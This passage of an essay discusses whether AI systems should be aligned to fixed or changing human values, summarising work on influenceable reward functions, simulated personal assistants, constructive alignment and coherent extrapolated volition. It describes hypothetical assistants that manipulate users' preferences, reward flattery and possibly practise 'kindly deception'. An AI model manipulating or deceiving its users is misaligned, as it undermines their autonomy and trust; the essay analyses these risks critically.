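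The law has drawbacks even where it works. More parents now don't know what their children are doing online, perhaps because some children have started to hide it. Other children may lose contact with friends or an audience for their views. In November 2026 the High Court heard two challenges, from a rights group and from Reddit, arguing that the ban restricts political communication. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, quotes Renee Jones, who is "fiercely afraid" of what social media can do to young people but opposes the ban because she thinks it will leave them unprepared for those dangers.

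Elster's doubt applies especially here, because adults passed the law and children, who can't vote, have to live with it. Adults make many rules to protect children, so this doesn't make the law wrong, but nobody can defend it as a promise the children made to themselves. The law requires an independent review within two years, so Australians will have a chance to reconsider it. Renee Jones's son Noah, one of the original plaintiffs in the rights group's case, has since turned 16, so the ban no longer applies to him. In two years he will be old enough to vote on whether it should still apply to others.

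## Should AI systems be built around a fixed set of human values?

Australians can repeal their age limit if they come to think it was a mistake. Engineers who build an AI system also make a choice that other people will live with, but they must make it before anyone uses the system and in a form a computer can score.

To build most chatbots, a company pays people to compare pairs of answers, then trains the system to give the kind they preferred. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that this fixes the system's target when the comparisons are collected, while users and the world keep changing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption, which makes the engineering easier but is unrealistic. People's judgments vary even within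 days, as the kidney study found, and using the system may change them further, as the AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions.

### Two ways to fail

An AI system that keeps old values can make people slower to abandon them. Suppose a company had trained an assistant on Americans' judgments in 1972, when many still supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, it might have told interracial couples who asked for advice that many reasonable people would object to their wedding. If most Americans had consulted it every day, opposition to interracial marriage might have taken longer to disappear.

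If a system instead follows whatever people want now, it can succeed by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health than when it keeps urging them to eat well. So it calms Alice down and orders fast food. She ends up content, though she would have been horrified if she had known at the start that this would happen.

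Nobody has to intend this result, because training favours whatever raises the score. Collecting new judgments every year wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since the company would be asking Alice after she had become content.

### Whose scores count?

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which lists the situations the system may meet, the actions it can take, how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The system searches for the way of acting that earns the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add the user to this model. She can be in several states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one to another.

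In one example, an app can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob now scores each day without the videos 10 and each day with them −100. A day of videos turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a day with videos 100 and a day without them −100. If the app then leaves him alone for a day, he becomes his old self again. Over three days, the totals depend on which version of Bob's scores the engineers add up.

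| Whose scores count | App leaves Bob alone | App shows videos daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start, for all three days | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's on each day, as he then is | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end, for all three days | 30 | 300 |

An app that counts only Bob's starting scores leaves him alone, while an app that counts his daily scores or his final scores converts him. Recommendation systems that count clicks resemble the app that uses daily scores, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the way chatbots are usually trained to the rule that uses final scores. People judge an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery or a confident tone if these win them over.

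Someone who favours using the scores Bob gives each day might say that if he hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first day of videos much lower, perhaps at −1,000. But showing the videos would still come out ahead by the thirteenth day, with a total of −1,000 + 12 × 100 = 200, against 130 for leaving him alone. And if Bob may lower his score to protect himself, the conspiracy theorist he would become may raise later scores to offset it.

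Using the starting scores protects Bob only because he starts out disliking the videos. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would favour showing them by 300 to −300, and if he later lost interest, the app would try to revive it, a small case of lock-in. The rule can also harm someone whose starting values seem admirable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

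Engineers could make the app plan only one day ahead, so it would never gain from converting Bob. But a system that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait, which attracts people immediately but loses their trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she dislikes the nudges as much as Bob dislikes the videos, but once she has some energy, she is as glad of them as the conspiracy theorist is of his videos. Many people who would want the app to leave Bob alone would let the trainer nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently. A formula that did so would also need information about how each change came about, which Ammann thinks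 determines whether a change of values is legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would score the action at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob but also stops the trainer. They compared eight rules and found that each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be of much use. With any of these rules, engineers must decide beforehand whose scores count or, for the cautious rule, what "doing nothing" means. Carroll and colleagues are still mildly hopeful, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

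### A thousand people and their assistants

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant. They simulated 1,000 people and represented each person's values as positions on 60 scales. Forty of the scales mattered to the whole society and 20 only to a person's own community. In the model, one set of positions suited conditions best at any given time, and that set either drifted slowly or jumped suddenly.

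At each step, people's values move slightly at random, towards their neighbours' values, and, as they learn from experience, towards whatever suits current conditions. Their values also move towards their assistant's picture of them, which is a running average of their past values and so always partly out of date. The researchers varied the strength of the assistant's pull, how quickly it updates its picture, the influence of neighbours, how fast people learn, and the size of the sudden changes. They call the pull "alignment strength", though they admit that this isn't the usual meaning of alignment.

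For one person in steadily drifting conditions, they derived how far her values lag behind. In time steps, the lag is

(1 + α/λ) / w,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. With their standard w of 0.05, she would be 20 steps behind if the assistant had no pull. With their standard α and λ, both 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. If α rises to 0.4, she is 100 steps behind, but raising λ to 0.4 as well brings the lag back to 40. An assistant with a strong influence therefore does less harm in this model if it notices quickly that its user has changed.

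A stronger pull also slowed recovery from sudden changes. After an extreme change, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 adapted quickly, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 remained poorly adapted. The second group kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Society as a whole can also change more slowly if its institutions respond to what people value. If institutions follow public opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, then by the researchers' formula, conditions would change at half the speed they otherwise would even if the assistants had no pull, at a third with the standard pull, and at a sixth with α at 0.4.

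These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the best values always lie ahead of people's current values and assistants pull people back, stronger assistants are bound to slow people down. The model shows how each of its parts affects the size of the delay, but it doesn't show that real assistants pull people back. The simulated people also never die or have children, so the model leaves out generational replacement.

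More importantly, Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that whatever suits current conditions is the right direction for people's values. They acknowledge that this could be wrong, for example if a society were giving up its protections for human rights. In that case, an assistant that reminded people of their old values might do some good. As a remedy, they suggest that the assistant weaken its pull and update faster when its user falls out of step with society. In Germany in 1933, an assistant that did this might have helped people get used to the new regime. So the remedy works only if someone has fixed a standard for telling good adaptation from bad, and the model doesn't include one.

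Developers can also write some values into a system directly. Tomašev and colleagues quote the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, published for its Claude models in January 2026, in which the company says that clear rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment can adapt to new ones. But when the researchers added a single set of developer's values to their model, it pulled distinct communities towards the same centre, even if neighbours had little influence on one another. That would give people who want societies to keep comparing different ways of life reason to worry.

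### Limits on influence

If AI systems will influence people's values anyway, developers could limit that influence instead of choosing a final set of values, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment*. They use "preferences" broadly, for everything from passing urges and practical goals to identity and lasting values. They argue that people form preferences partly by using tools and dealing with others, so no finished set exists for a system to discover.

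They suggest five limits. A system shouldn't set people's momentary wants against their deeper commitments. People should be able to look back on what happened and endorse it. The system shouldn't move them too far from how they would otherwise have developed, and it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unclear what people want, the system should keep their options open.

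Hanna's case illustrates the limit on movement. She demanded 10 minutes a week for each company that saw her records. Suppose she would keep demanding 10 without an AI assistant, but with one she would demand 9 after a month, 8 after two months and 7 after three. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which total 6. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at any one time and the total. With caps of 2 and 5, this assistant would exceed both, but with caps of 4 and 10 it would be acceptable.

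The limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not. Conspiracy videos make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. Asking people to look back on what the app did would not have been enough to protect Bob, because he approves of it after watching the videos.

But somebody has to set the caps and decide what to compare people with. For a pupil, the right comparison may be with someone taught by a human tutor. If a person with an addiction were compared with someone who got no help, recovery would count as excessive influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that their five limits aren't the only possible ones, and that developers also have to decide which changes are improvements. They offer a mathematical sketch and don't test it on a real system. An assistant would also have to estimate how much weight Hanna gives to privacy,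 which her friends couldn't do just by watching her.

### What people would want if they knew more

An older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), aims at what people would want after thinking better than they do now. It introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred wouldn't just hand him box A.

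Fred also wants to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he understood himself better and had become that person, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that helping Fred kill Steve wouldn't really give Fred what he wants.

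Yudkowsky wanted a future superintelligent AI to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wish they were, and then to act where those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that the AI shouldn't destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone.

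The proposal is meant to avoid both failures. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they might have told it to seek glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky suspected that some ordinary modern practice would one day seem as terrible as slavery does now, and he wanted the AI to discover this by following people's moral growth. Such an AI would also have little reason to flatter Alice, because a better-informed Alice would see through the flattery.

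The proposal still needs a fixed starting point. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", meaning that programmers must first define a procedure for working out people's improved wishes, even if those wishes later replace it. The procedure has to specify what counts as thinking better and whose wishes to include. The Arbital article proposes including everyone now alive but not animals or the dead, partly because this is a simple line that people could agree on. A commenter notes that others could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for giving more weight to people with more influence.

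Arbital also considers what should happen if 90 percent of people, after this reflection, would still approve of enslaving artificial minds that can suffer. It suggests rejecting the result if the AI's builders would object to it after the same kind of reflection. The AI would then repeat the procedure, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. That may be a sensible precaution, but it makes some concern for others a fixed value, whatever most people would want.

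People's improved wishes may not agree on much. Yudkowsky imagines religious fundamentalists who are about to complete a superintelligence and ask themselves what they would want if an atheist were building it instead. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the two sides eventually accept each other's arguments and find that they agree, but it doesn't consider the idea very useful as a guide for AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single consistent endpoint either. Bykvist's doubt also applies, since more information needn't change an ideal that someone holds unconditionally. Even Arbital advises against trying the proposal with the first superintelligent AI, because it is too hard to get right.

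### Fixing how a system behaves

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) suggests fixing a few standards for how AI systems behave and leaving people to disagree about ultimate goals. The standards are accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help people achieve almost any goal. Yudkowsky's procedure needs some of them too, since an AI needs accurate information to work out what people would want if they knew more. But the AI might conclude that wiser people would approve of some kindly deception, and would then deceive people, which a fixed standard of honesty would forbid.

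Usefulness alone can't justify all of these standards. A dictator would also want his machines to be accurate, competent and predictable, and he might do better if they lied to everyone but him. So a developer who wants a system to be honest with all its users has to defend honesty as a value, not just as a way to help people get what they want.

A fixed rule of honesty would prevent some of the harm in Alice's case, because her assistant couldn't tell her that fast food was good for her. The assistant could still calm her by choosing which true things to mention. If it also had to remind her, before placing the order, of what she had asked for and why, she would at least know that she was going against her earlier request.
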